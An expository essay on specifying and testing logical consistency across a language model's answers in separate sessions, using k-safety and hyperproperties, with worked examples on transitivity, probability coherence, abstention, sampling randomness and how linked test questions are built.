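# Logical consistency across three or more model answers: stating it, testing it and judging what a pass is worth

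## What it means to put a requirement on several answers at once

A language model is logically consistent when its answers to related questions do not contradict one another. Most tests of these models score each answer against a correct one. A consistency test compares the model's answers with one another, so researchers can run it even when nobody knows the correct answer, such as on forecasts of future events.

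Suppose a nurse uses a language model to help decide which emergency patients the doctor should see first. The nurse describes two patients at a time, each pair in a new session, and asks which case is more urgent. The model puts A, who has chest pain, before B, who has a high fever. It then puts B before C, who has a head injury, and C before A. Each answer comes with a reason that a clinician might accept, and any two of the answers are compatible. The first two, for example, give the order A, B, C. But the three cannot all be right, because no order of the patients fits them all. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, gave three language models comparisons of this kind, using emergency patients and homeless households waiting for housing. They call the pattern a circular triad and treat it as the smallest unit of intransitive judgment.

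### Traces, safety and the number k

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs, has a vocabulary for such requirements. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of its possible executions, called traces. Each trace is the sequence of states the system passes through. For a language model, a trace is the record of one question asked in a fresh session and its answer, and the system is the set of all such records the model could produce.

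A trace property is a set of permitted traces. A system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set, so an inspector can check each trace without comparing it to the others. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read a file. This rule is also a safety property, which means that it forbids some "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo.

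No set of permitted traces can express the requirement that the nurse needs. The answer "C before A" is fine from a model that ranks the patients C, A, B, but whether it is acceptable depends on what the model answers in other sessions. Clarkson and Schneider instead define a hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of traces. It amounts to a list of permitted systems, and a system satisfies it if its whole set of traces is on the list. A limit on the mean response time over all executions is also a hyperproperty, since a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are quick.

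Safety carries over to this level once the bad thing may be a finite set of traces instead of a single one. A k-safety property is a requirement whose every violation can be shown by at most k traces. In full: whenever a system T breaks the requirement, there is a set M of at most k finite traces, each of them the beginning of some trace of T, such that every system that can produce all of M breaks the requirement as well. The last clause carries over the condition that nothing can undo the bad thing. Putting a thousand more questions to the triage model adds traces to the record and removes none, so the circle stays. The limit on mean response time behaves differently, because enough quick runs will always bring a bad average down, and no finite set of slow ones settles the matter. It is a hyperproperty without being a safety property. (Some requirements do forbid finite sets of traces but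 put no ceiling on their size, and so are k-safety for no k.)

When k = 1, the definition reduces to ordinary safety. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) uses a bank's credit-screening model as its example. The requirement that a person with no income be denied a loan has k = 1, since a single approval breaks it. The requirement that a refused applicant still be refused if their income falls has k = 2. Refusing a loan at an income of 30,000 and approving one at 20,000 are each acceptable alone, but together they break the requirement if the two applications are otherwise identical. Transitivity, which the triage model broke, has k = 3. *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally* (D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer, 2022) lists it among the standard program properties of this family, along with determinism (k = 2) and associativity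 (k = 4).

### If the inputs stand in relation P, the answers must stand in relation Q

Nearly every test of this kind has the same form. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write it as follows for a model f:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …), for all inputs x₁, x₂, …

P is a human-verifiable relation among the questions. Q is a relation that must logically hold among the correct answers whenever P holds among the questions. One of their examples is a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. Whether or not that figure is right, the forecaster must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. They applied the scheme to chess engines, to forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and to legal judgments.

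For the three patients, P holds if the questions are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?", with the same descriptions and the same standard of urgency each time. Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight combinations, and Q rules out two of them, (A, B, C) and (B, C, A). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does the same check in steps, first taking two comparisons and checking whether they form a chain. If they do, a third comparison, the "closure leg", must confirm the order that the chain implies. If the first two answers are that A beats B and that C beats B, there is no chain, so either answer to the third is allowed and the set does not count towards the score.

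A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. This holds only if Q is true of the correct answers, and whoever writes the test has to be sure of that beforehand. Correct answers to some questions can form a circle. A perfect forecaster, asked about each pairing of three football teams, could truthfully say that A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, because each team's style may trouble the next. Q is a sound requirement for urgency as long as the hospital means to treat patients in a single queue, since then some order must exist.

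Programmers have notations for the same form. In Nomos, the specification language of Christakis and colleagues, lines that begin with "requires" state P and lines that begin with "ensures" state Q, with ordinary code between them that calls the model. D'Osualdo and colleagues write {P} [1: t₁, …, n: tₙ] {Q}, where t₁ to tₙ are the programs that run. In this form, determinism is the requirement that if two runs of a program start with equal values in the relevant variables, they end with equal values in those variables.

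### A fresh session for each question

Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who watches a system produce its states and may reset it at any time to begin a new execution. For a language model, starting a fresh session is the reset. If the nurse asks all three questions in one conversation, without a reset, the result is one trace containing three answers. "No circle within a conversation" is then a requirement on a single trace, with k = 1. It is also much easier to meet, because the model has its earlier answers in its context when it gives the later ones.

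The probabilities make the difference plain. In separate sessions the chance of a particular set of answers is a product of independent terms:

Pr(y₁ | x₁) · Pr(y₂ | x₂) · Pr(y₃ | x₃)

In one conversation each answer depends on everything before it:

Pr(y₁ | x₁) · Pr(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) · Pr(y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃)

Pokharel and colleagues describe a ranking method that shows what the second arrangement can hide. It shuffles the candidates at random and then reports every comparison according to the shuffled order. Within one run, its answers are never circular, but they carry no information about the patients. If the method reshuffles for each question, every answer becomes a coin flip, and on average one in four sets of three candidates comes out circular.

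Language models are influenced by their own earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for each of a set of cities. They then repeated each question with advice attributed to another model and asked for a final answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and a placeholder replaced it in the other half. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed. The percentages may not carry over to other models or tasks, since Gemma 3 12B is small by current standards and the task is narrow, but the experiment isolates the effect because only the visibility of the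 first answer differed.

Asking for several answers in one output can also make them agree more with each other but less with the problem as stated. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere, either with one query per location or with all locations in a single completion. The values from single completions were more consistent with each other, but they fitted the stated type of curve less often because an early mistake shaped later values. To the experimenters' surprise, the separate answers still formed coherent curves, so a model can pass a consistency test across sessions when it has a settled view to draw on.

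Earlier conversation can make a model's answers less consistent as well as more consistent. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-Instruct gave different answers to some of the questions that recurred in a set of 100 conversations, depending on what had come before. A tester who uses one long conversation therefore measures a mixture of the model's answer to the question and its reaction to the history. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, puts a claim and its negation to the model in separate queries for a similar reason. Its measure adds the probabilities of the two, and a joint question would not yield them independently. Consistency within a conversation still matters to the person having it, but a test of it answers a separate question.

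### Running k copies side by side

Clarkson and Schneider prove that k-safety reduces to ordinary safety. The k-product Sᵏ consists of k copies of a system S run in parallel, so each state of Sᵏ is a k-tuple of states of S. For every k-safety property of S, there is an ordinary safety property that Sᵏ has exactly when S has the k-safety property. In the triage case, the product is a box holding three copies of the model, which takes three questions and returns three answers. One trace of the box can therefore show a circle that would take three traces of the model.

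For programs this yields a method of proof. *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how to show that a program P is deterministic. A verifier writes P followed by a copy P′ with its own memory, assumes equal inputs and proves equal outputs. Tools for ordinary safety can then look for an invariant, a statement that holds at the start, that every step preserves and that excludes the bad thing. When the copies have the same structure, the proof can often step through them together and track only how they relate, which is usually easier than working out what each copy computes.

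The method extends to neural networks with numerical inputs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) composes a network with itself to check global robustness, roughly the requirement that nearby inputs get nearby outputs everywhere, so a counterexample is a pair of traces. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same requirement for feed-forward networks whose inputs have a lower and an upper bound in each dimension. Even with these limits, verification takes a lot of computation. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises is exactly as hard as certifying robustness. For networks with sigmoid units, this is hard enough that existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or give up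 completeness, the guarantee that they will settle every case.

The theorem remains true for a large language model, but the proof is out of reach. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the enormous range of inputs and outputs, the randomness of generation and the small probabilities of the behaviours that matter. Linked questions are also hard to specify formally. In the loan example, P is an inequality between two incomes, and a solver can reason about all the pairs that satisfy it. For questions in ordinary language, P may be "the second question denies what the first one asserts". No formula picks out all the pairs of English sentences that satisfy this condition, so a solver cannot be given the full set of inputs that "for all inputs" covers.

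To test such a requirement, the tester takes a question, changes it in a way that guarantees P, gives the model both versions and checks Q on the answers. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and Christakis and colleagues automated it for their specifications. Their program draws an input, transforms it, discards it if the "requires" conditions fail, calls the model and records any breach of an "ensures" condition. Across eight pairings of a dataset with a model, from credit data to spoken commands, they specified 52 properties and found violations of 33. As Fluri and colleagues observe, one violation shows that the model lacks the property, but no number of passes can rule out violations on untested questions.

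### When the model draws its answers at random

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), draws one at random, appends it and repeats. Nazeri and colleagues picture the possible answers to a fixed prompt as a tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is one complete answer, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. Each leaf is a trace, so a single question has a great many traces. The k-safety property is about the system that contains all of them, including those the tester did not draw.

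It is hard to turn the randomness off completely. Most interfaces have offered a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely token, but the AI company Thinking Machines notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial interfaces are not deterministic even then. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, for two small models from 2024, exact repeats at temperature zero led to distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run differed. These are differences in wording, and many of them will not change the verdict. GPT-5 does not let the user set the temperature at all, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

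The strict property therefore fails as soon as one possible draw violates it. Suppose the triage model, asked in fresh sessions, puts A before B in 95% of draws, B before C in 95% and A before C in 95%. Most people would call that a clear ranking. The chance that one draw of each answer forms a circle is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 in one direction plus 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 in the other, or 4.75%. A tester who repeats the three questions fifty times has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one circle. Since a sampling model rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, almost every such model breaks almost every strict property, so a pass or fail alone can't distinguish good models from bad ones.

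There are several ways to handle randomness in the outputs. Christakis and colleagues tested a program that steers a simulated moon landing in which chance affects the engines. They had it play ten games on the original terrain and ten on an easier one, using the same random seed for each matched pair, and required at least as many wins on the easier terrain. This requirement covers 20 games at once, so k = 20. Fluri and colleagues mention averaging several outputs, in which case the test applies to the averaged answer.

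The other course is to limit how often violations occur, say to 1% of sets of linked questions. Such a limit resembles the one on mean response time. A tester who sees only the answers can never prove outright that a model exceeds it, because any finite number of circular sets of answers could be bad luck, though that explanation soon becomes far-fetched. A tester who also has the token probabilities can sometimes prove it for a given set of questions. Nazeri and colleagues add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they have found to one prompt, and the sum is a lower bound on the true chance of harm, however many answers they missed. The same arithmetic works for answers from three fresh sessions. The probability of each circular set of answers is the product of the three separate probabilities, and once the circular sets already found for the given questions add up to more than 1%,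 the model is certainly over the limit on those questions.

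## Writing the requirement and counting the answers it needs

A tester who writes a consistency requirement has to decide how many questions go into one test, because some violations cannot show up in a test with too few. The table lists common requirements with the k of each. In the formulas, f(P) is the model's yes or no to claim P, A ≻ B means the model puts A before B, and p(A) is the probability it states for event A. Every answer comes from a fresh session.

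| Requirement | Formula | k |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | f(P) = yes exactly when f(not P) = no | 2 |
| An implication fixed by the design of the questions (Q follows from P) | if f(P) = yes, then f(Q) = yes | 2 |
| An implication that the model itself has to accept | if f(P) = yes and f(P implies Q) = yes, then f(Q) = yes | 3 |
| Transitivity | if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C | 3 |
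| Probability of two events together | p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A) | 3 |
| Probability of at least one of two events | p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B) | 4 |
| n mutually exclusive events | p(E₁) + … + p(Eₙ) ≤ 1 | n |

Each k is the smallest number of answers that is enough to reveal any violation of the formula. A single violation that disappears when any one answer is removed shows that no smaller number is enough. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, 50% on Sunday, 20% on both days and 90% on at least one of them. The first two figures should have the same sum as the last two, but they add up to 100% and the last two to 110%, so at least one of the four is wrong. If any one of them is missing, some value for it makes the other three fit. Other violations of the same formula need fewer answers. If a model gives 90% to Saturday, 90% to Sunday and 10% to both,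 the chance of rain on at least one day would have to be 170%, so those three answers are already inconsistent.

The number of answers a requirement needs, k, can differ from the number of inputs it mentions. One specification by Christakis and colleagues takes two hotel reviews and builds a third by adding the second review's complaints to the first. The model must not rate the combined review as more positive than the first. The requirement involves three reviews, but the model rates only two of them, so k = 2. Associativity needs more answers than inputs. If a model merges two sets of notes into one, merging A with B and then with C should give the same result as merging A with the merger of B and C. D'Osualdo and colleagues count four calls for these three inputs, because two of the outputs go back in as inputs.

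The two implication rows differ in where the implication comes from. "The patient has a broken wrist" implies "the patient has a broken bone" by the meaning of the words, so the tester can assume the implication and compare just two answers. "If interest rates rise, house prices will fall" is an opinion. A model that expects interest rates to rise and house prices to hold steady has not contradicted itself unless it also accepts the link between them. A tester who scores this case with the two-answer formula will report disagreements with the tester as violations.

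Once the answers are collected, checking any row takes only a truth table or a little arithmetic. Tests of harmful output also need a way to label each response as harmful or harmless. Nazeri and colleagues assume an oracle that does this, which could be, for example, a fine-tuned language model or human moderators.

### Negation, and what other claims add to it

Negation by itself is a requirement on only two answers, though people sometimes give it as an example of a requirement on three or more. A model violates it by saying yes to both P and "not P", or no to both. Adding another claim raises the number to three. A model that accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q" has given three answers that cannot all be right, though any two of them can.

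Judgment aggregation, the study of how groups can combine their members' yes-or-no judgments, calls such cases minimally inconsistent sets. The statements in such a set cannot all be true, but removing any one of them leaves statements that can. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that a claim and its negation always form a minimally inconsistent set of size two, and it calls a list of questions "non-simple" if it also has one of size three or more. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) uses a more general property. A list of questions has the k-median property if every inconsistent selection of answers to it contains an inconsistent selection of at most k answers. For a list of yes-or-no questions, the smallest such k is the number that a tester needs. It is two for the list "P" and "P and Q", and three once the list also includes "Q". Finding this number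 for a long list of complicated claims can be very hard. The 2014 paper describes even deciding whether two is enough as highly intractable.

The number also matters to a tester who asks each question several times and keeps the majority answer, in order to smooth out the randomness. Suppose the questions are whether a patient's fever comes from an infection, whether it comes from a drug, whether it comes from heatstroke, and whether it comes from one of these three. The tester puts all four to the model in three rounds. Each time the model names a different cause and says yes to the last question. Every round is consistent, but the majority answers are no, no, no and yes, which cannot all be right. (The pattern is that of an example in the 2014 paper, with three voters in place of the three rounds.)

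The same paper proves that, with an odd number of consistent rounds, majority answers are guaranteed to be consistent exactly when the list has the 2-median property. One direction holds because two answers that each won more than half of the rounds must have occurred together in at least one round, so if they contradicted each other, that round would have been inconsistent. When a minimally inconsistent set has three or more answers, each can win a majority without all of them occurring in the same round, so a violation among majority answers does not show that the model contradicted itself in any one round.

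### When checks on three answers catch everything

Comparisons are the best case for a tester. Suppose the model has compared every pair of items on a list once and has always named a winner. If its answers contain a circle of any length, they also contain a circular triad, so a tester only has to look for circles of three to find out whether there are any.

The proof takes the shortest circle in the answers, in which the model puts x₁ over x₂, x₂ over x₃, and so on up to xₘ over x₁. This circle has at least three members, because the model compared each pair only once. Suppose it had four or more. If the model put x₃ over x₁, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a circle of three. If it put x₁ over x₃, dropping x₂ leaves a circle with one fewer member. Either way there is a circle shorter than the shortest, which is impossible, so the shortest circle has exactly three members. A list of 10 items takes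 45 comparisons and contains 120 triads. If none of these triads is circular, all 45 answers fit a single order.

The theorem applies only when the model has compared every pair. Suppose the tester has asked about only four pairs, and the model has put A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. No order fits these answers, but they contain no circular triad, because the model has not compared all three pairs among any three of the items. More generally, if n items form a circle and the model has made no other comparisons among them, it takes all n answers to show the inconsistency, because any n − 1 of them form a chain, which is consistent.

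The tester can fix this by also asking the model to compare A with C. If it picks A, then A, C and D form a circular triad. If it picks C, then A, B and C form one.

The repair can fail if the model is allowed to answer with a tie. For example, it may say that A and C are level, and that B and D are too. Every pair now has an answer, but the circle of four remains and no triad is circular. If a tie means exactly equal rank, then "A over B, B over C, A level with C" is itself impossible, and checks on three answers again catch every inconsistency, though with a longer list of forbidden patterns. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the notion of an inconsistent triad to ties, which the classic work of Kendall and Babington Smith left out. Four items can then have four inconsistent triads, compared with at most two when ties are not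 allowed. If a tie only means that the model cannot say which comes first, no three of its answers conflict, and the tester needs all four answers in the circle to show an inconsistency.

### Chains of implications

Yes-or-no claims in general have no such limit. Take these four statements: the road is icy; if the road is icy, the buses stop; if the buses stop, the school closes; the school is not closed. They cannot all be true, but any three of them can be true together.

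A chain of any length behaves in the same way. Let the statements be

p₁, p₁ implies p₂, p₂ implies p₃, …, pₙ₋₁ implies pₙ, not pₙ.

The n + 1 statements, consisting of p₁, the implication from pᵢ to pᵢ₊₁ for each i from 1 to n − 1, and "not pₙ", are inconsistent because p₁ and the implications together entail pₙ. Every proper subset is consistent, because removing any one statement allows the others to hold together. Without p₁, every claim can be false. Without "not pₙ", every claim can be true. Without the implication from pᵢ to pᵢ₊₁, the claims up to pᵢ can be true and the rest false.

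Full logical consistency is therefore not k-safety for any fixed k. For k = 10, a system might accept the eleven statements in a chain of ten claims and answer nothing else. The system is inconsistent, but any ten of its answers could also have come from a consistent system, so ten answers cannot prove the inconsistency. The same argument with a longer chain rules out any larger k. A finite number of answers is still enough to prove any violation, because by the compactness theorem of logic an inconsistent set of statements always has a finite inconsistent subset.

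Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example from security. A system stores a secret by splitting it into k shares, and it can output a share as one of its actions. Its executions must never, taken together, output all k shares, because those are enough to rebuild the secret. Any k − 1 shares are permitted, so this is a k-safety property. The broader requirement, that for every k a system may not output all the shares of a secret split k ways, is still a safety requirement, because a finite set of traces can show any breach. But there is no single k for which it is k-safety. The statements in a chain are like the shares, in that they conflict only when all of them are present.

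If the model has to say yes or no to every claim, a tester can find a contradiction among at most three answers by also asking about the claims in the middle of the chain. In the example, the tester also asks whether the buses have stopped. If the model says no, that clashes with its answers on the icy road and the first implication. If it says yes, that clashes with its answers on the second implication and the open school. In a longer chain, a model that accepts both pₙ and "not pₙ" has contradicted itself in two answers. Otherwise it accepts p₁ and rejects pₙ, so some claim along the chain is the first it rejects. Its answers on that claim, the one before it and the implication between them are inconsistent.

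The argument also applies beyond chains. "And", "or" and "implies" each join two claims into a third, so each line of their truth tables involves at most three sentences. If a model answers yes or no to every sentence and obeys every line, its answers give each basic claim a truth value and each compound claim the value that follows, so they are consistent. Consistency in propositional logic therefore has k = 3 for a model that answers yes or no to every sentence. At most three answers are then needed to show a violation, but finding them can take a great many questions, because the tester may have to ask about every part of every compound claim.

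A fixed list of questions also limits how many answers it can take to show a violation. If a model gives one answer to each of 500 questions, no violation takes more than 500 answers to show. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) makes the same observation about programs with a limited set of possible inputs, but adds that this maximum is probably too high to lead to a practical method unless the set is very small.

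### Three events at 50% each

A model's probabilities can pass every check of two answers at a time and still be inconsistent. For example, three candidates stand in an election that only one can win, and a model gives each of them a 50% chance in separate sessions. A tester who checks two candidates at a time finds nothing wrong, because any two of the answers add up to 100% and would both be right if the third candidate had no chance. But all three add up to 150%, so they cannot all be right.

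The example extends to any number of events. If n candidates each have a chance of 1/(n − 1), any n − 1 of the answers add up to exactly 100%, but all n add up to more. For instance, five candidates at 25% each pass every check on four of them, but the five answers add up to 125%. This is why k = n in the last row of the table.

*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) discusses an old puzzle of the same kind, which physicists connect with quantum theory. A suitor predicts which of three closed boxes hold a gem, then must open two that he has predicted to be both full or both empty. One always turns out to be full and the other empty. Any single pair of boxes could give this result, but no way of filling all three could give it for every pair, because at least two of the three must be alike.

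Each number of events has its own k, but no single k works for the requirement that covers all numbers of events. Yasuoka and Terauchi found the same pattern in limits on how much a program may reveal about a secret input. One standard measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs the program can produce. A limit of three bits allows eight different outputs, so it takes nine runs with nine different outputs to show a violation, and k = 9. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) shows that if the limit is part of the problem and can take any value, no k is large enough for every limit.

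Here too, it helps to ask an extra question: what is the chance that either the first or the second candidate wins? If the answer is 100%, it conflicts with the 50% for the third candidate. If it is lower, it conflicts with the 50% answers for the first two, which should add up to it. Either way, at most three answers are needed to show the violation. For larger sets of linked events, it is simpler to use a linear program to check whether any probability distribution fits all the stated figures.

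### When the model may answer "don't know"

Suppose a model accepts that a patient takes warfarin and that anyone who takes warfarin should avoid aspirin. Asked whether this patient should avoid aspirin, it answers "I don't know". Its answers are consistent, because everything it has accepted can be true together. But they are not closed under implication, since it has accepted P and "P implies Q" without accepting Q.

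When only yes and no are allowed, the difference disappears, because a model that fails to accept Q has said no to Q, which contradicts its other two answers. The third answer option therefore splits one requirement into two. A violation is a set of answers that cannot all be right, so the warfarin case is not a violation. Under this definition, a model that answers "don't know" to every question has no violations.

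*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* requires a group's judgments to be consistent and, separately, complete, meaning that the group takes a side on every question. One procedure it studies takes a majority vote on the premises and then accepts whatever follows from them. This procedure guarantees a consistent result only if the choice of premises is restricted, and a complete one only if the conclusions are restricted so that the premises always decide them.

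Testers of language models have reason to separate contradictions from abstentions, and to report how often a model contradicts itself alongside how often it abstains on a question that its own answers settle. Counting abstentions as contradictions penalises caution as error, but leaving them out lets a model improve its score by answering fewer questions. Abstaining may also be the better response when a conclusion looks wrong to the model but it can't tell which premise is at fault.

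Closure for a given P and Q has k = 3, as long as the tester records "don't know" as an answer. Because a model draws its answers at random, a tester might require only that a model which accepts the premises reaches the conclusion in some session, but this looser version is harder to test. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) studies requirements of this kind, in which for any k traces there must exist l further traces that fit together with them. In the warfarin case k is 2 and l is 1. Fifty sessions that end in "don't know" do not refute the requirement, since the fifty-first might end in a yes. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system which satisfies a safety requirement still satisfies it after losing some of its traces. The looser requirement is not a safety requirement, because it fails if the system loses the only session that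 ends in a yes.

### A limit on the violation rate

A limit on how often violations occur is not a k-safety property when the supply of questions is unlimited, because no finite set of answers can refute it. Suppose the limit is 1% and a tester finds violations in 50 of the first 100 sets of linked questions. If the next 4,900 sets are clean, the rate falls to 1%. Any finite record can be followed by enough clean sets to bring the rate within the limit.

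A limit on mean response time also cannot be refuted by any finite observation. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement hyperliveness, which means that every finite observation is compatible with some system that satisfies it. They also note that a limit on the longest response time in each execution would be a safety requirement. The counterpart for a language model is to forbid all violations, which is again the strict requirement that almost every model breaks.

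A limit on the number of violations avoids the problem, because later answers cannot reduce a count. If a model may produce at most five circular triads in all, six break the limit, and six triads contain at most 18 answers. Yasuoka and Terauchi's two ways of measuring a leak show the same contrast. A login program that reveals only whether a guess matches the password has two possible outputs, so by the measure that counts outputs it leaks one bit, however many passwords there are. Shannon's measure averages the information over all the possible passwords. It gives about 0.81 bits with four passwords and about 0.54 with eight, because the extra passwords mostly add runs with the same output, "no match". An upper limit on the count therefore has a k once the limit is fixed, but an upper limit on the average has none, since further traces can always lower the average.

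A count of violations, however, only makes sense for a test of fixed size, because a model that is asked ten times as many questions will produce more violations. The moon-landing test by Christakis and colleagues can use a count because it fixes the number of games in advance.

Clarkson and Schneider remark that the mean of an infinite set needs a definition, and that some sets have no mean. A rate over unlimited questions must likewise be defined relative to something, which for a language model is usually a probability distribution over questions. The limit then applies to the probability that a randomly drawn set of linked questions produces a violation. *Lumos* (2025) offers a language for such specifications, in which the tester writes a probabilistic program that builds the prompts and calls the model. One of its examples adds a new query to the first prompt and the model's reply,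 which makes a conversation and therefore a single trace. A program for linked questions would instead start each call in a new conversation.

The evidence for or against such a specification is statistical. If a model violates the requirement in 1% of random sets or more, the chance that 299 independent sets all pass is below 5%. Passing all 299 is therefore fair evidence that the violation rate is under 1% for questions drawn by that program. It is little evidence about questions the program rarely produces, where the rate could be much higher.

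## Building the linked questions, asking them and allowing for chance

To build a set of linked questions, a tester needs a relation that is certain to hold among their correct answers. The relation can come from a sentence template, a database of rules, a division of the possible outcomes, or questions that a language model writes and a person then checks. These sources differ in cost per set and in how they produce wrong relations. Wrong relations do more harm than clumsy wording because they lead the tester to record violations where the model's answers were consistent.

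### Templates

A template is a sentence pattern with slots to fill. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used templates to build 350 families of five questions. In one family, a question states that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The other four restate the problem with a contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining), a double negation, a single negation that turns the correct answer into "no", and a passive verb. Templates take little effort to use, and the tester knows both the correct answers and the relation between them. But a mistake in a template recurs in every question built from it.

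Gu and Chen therefore read all 350 base questions before they wrote any reformulations. They then checked that each reformulation kept or reversed the answer as intended, and revised those that did not. They did not measure how often two readers agreed, and they describe the audit as internal quality control. One of their published examples is still mislabelled. The base question asks whether it is true that cats are mammals, and its "contrapositive" asks whether someone who claimed the opposite would be incorrect. The correct answer to both is yes, so the pair produces no false violations. But a contrapositive is formed from an if-then statement, and the base question contains none, so a failure on this pair is not evidence about how the model handles contrapositives.

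Testers can also build linked questions by applying fixed rules to existing ones. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes paired prompts, with and without negation, from six benchmarks. The main difficulty is the scope of the negation. "All the patients did not recover" can mean that none recovered or that some did not, and only the second reading is the exact opposite of "all the patients recovered". The benchmark leaves out questions whose scope the rules could not settle, and questions containing conjunctions that would have needed rewriting. After review, 105,048 of the 126,756 pairs remained, a loss of about one in six. The selection did not depend on whether a model answered a question correctly. A test made only of questions that some model gets right would lean towards easy ones.

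### Rule bases

Researchers have already collected many everyday rules in databases. For *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) started from ConceptNet, a public collection of facts about common concepts. They chose 121 concepts, avoiding words with two meanings such as "bat", and turned the facts into rules. For example, the entry linking "dog" to "tail" became "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". They then removed false rules by hand, which left 1,836. Each rule applies to every entity that fits it, so just 85 animals and plants produced 12,525 sentences with true-or-false labels.

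The rules also included 388 pairs of categories that exclude each other, such as "dog" and "bird". Kassner and colleagues found these by assuming that neighbours in a taxonomy never overlap, which they call an approximation. The assumption works for animals, but "singer" and "actor" are both kinds of performer, and one person can be both. The implications have exceptions too. A Manx cat has no tail, so a model that correctly says so breaks the rule that cats have tails. Kassner and colleagues call their labels "silver" because the rules are not guaranteed to hold for every entity.

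In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) estimate how often raw rules go wrong. For each of five relations, they drew 2,000 candidates from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and YAGO, a database of facts about named things. GPT-5o-mini then checked each candidate for natural grammar, a single clear meaning, familiar entities and true facts. Between 915 and 1,468 candidates per relation passed all four checks.

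Two people independently judged a sample of 50 unfiltered candidates for each relation. They accepted 86% of the three-step chains of categories ("a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal"), but only 62% of the negations and 46% of the pairs of places that should exclude each other. Each also accepted at least 88% of the candidates the model let through, so the filter removed most of the bad ones. The sample is small, though. The model let through 25 of the 50 pairs of places, and one annotator rejected three of these, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about 3% and 31%. That range is wide for a test meant to detect violation rates of a few per cent.

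### Dividing the possible outcomes

Some linked questions can be built without a database. Listing outcomes that exclude each other, such as the possible winners of an election, takes almost no effort and works for events that have not happened yet.

Errors arise when the listed outcomes overlap or leave out a possibility. "Interest rates will rise" and "interest rates will fall" exclude each other, but rates may also stay where they are. A tester who requires the two probabilities to add up to 100% will fault a sensible forecaster who gives 40% to each. The same problem occurs with yes-or-no answers. Richardson and colleagues require exactly one of "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in France" to hold, which is right because Paris is in one of the two countries. If the pair were Germany and Italy, a model that correctly rejected both statements would fail. When the tester is not sure that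 the list is complete, it is safer to require only that the answers are not both yes.

### Questions that a model writes

A language model can write linked questions about almost anything, including topics that no template or database covers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, from news articles and from GPT-4o. Of more than 500 questions from the two sites, 242 passed an automatic check for clarity. GPT-4o then combined base questions into sets such as P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q".

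Random combinations of questions tend to be absurd, such as the value of SpaceX on condition that Sri Lanka grows more rice. Paleka and colleagues therefore had a model score 2,000 combinations for how relevant the questions were to each other and kept the best 200 for each requirement. They used another model call to reject sets that lacked the intended structure. Forecasting questions come with detailed rules for deciding the outcome, so two questions with exactly opposite titles may not have exactly opposite rules. The method costs little per question, but the writer and the checker are both language models and may make the same mistake.

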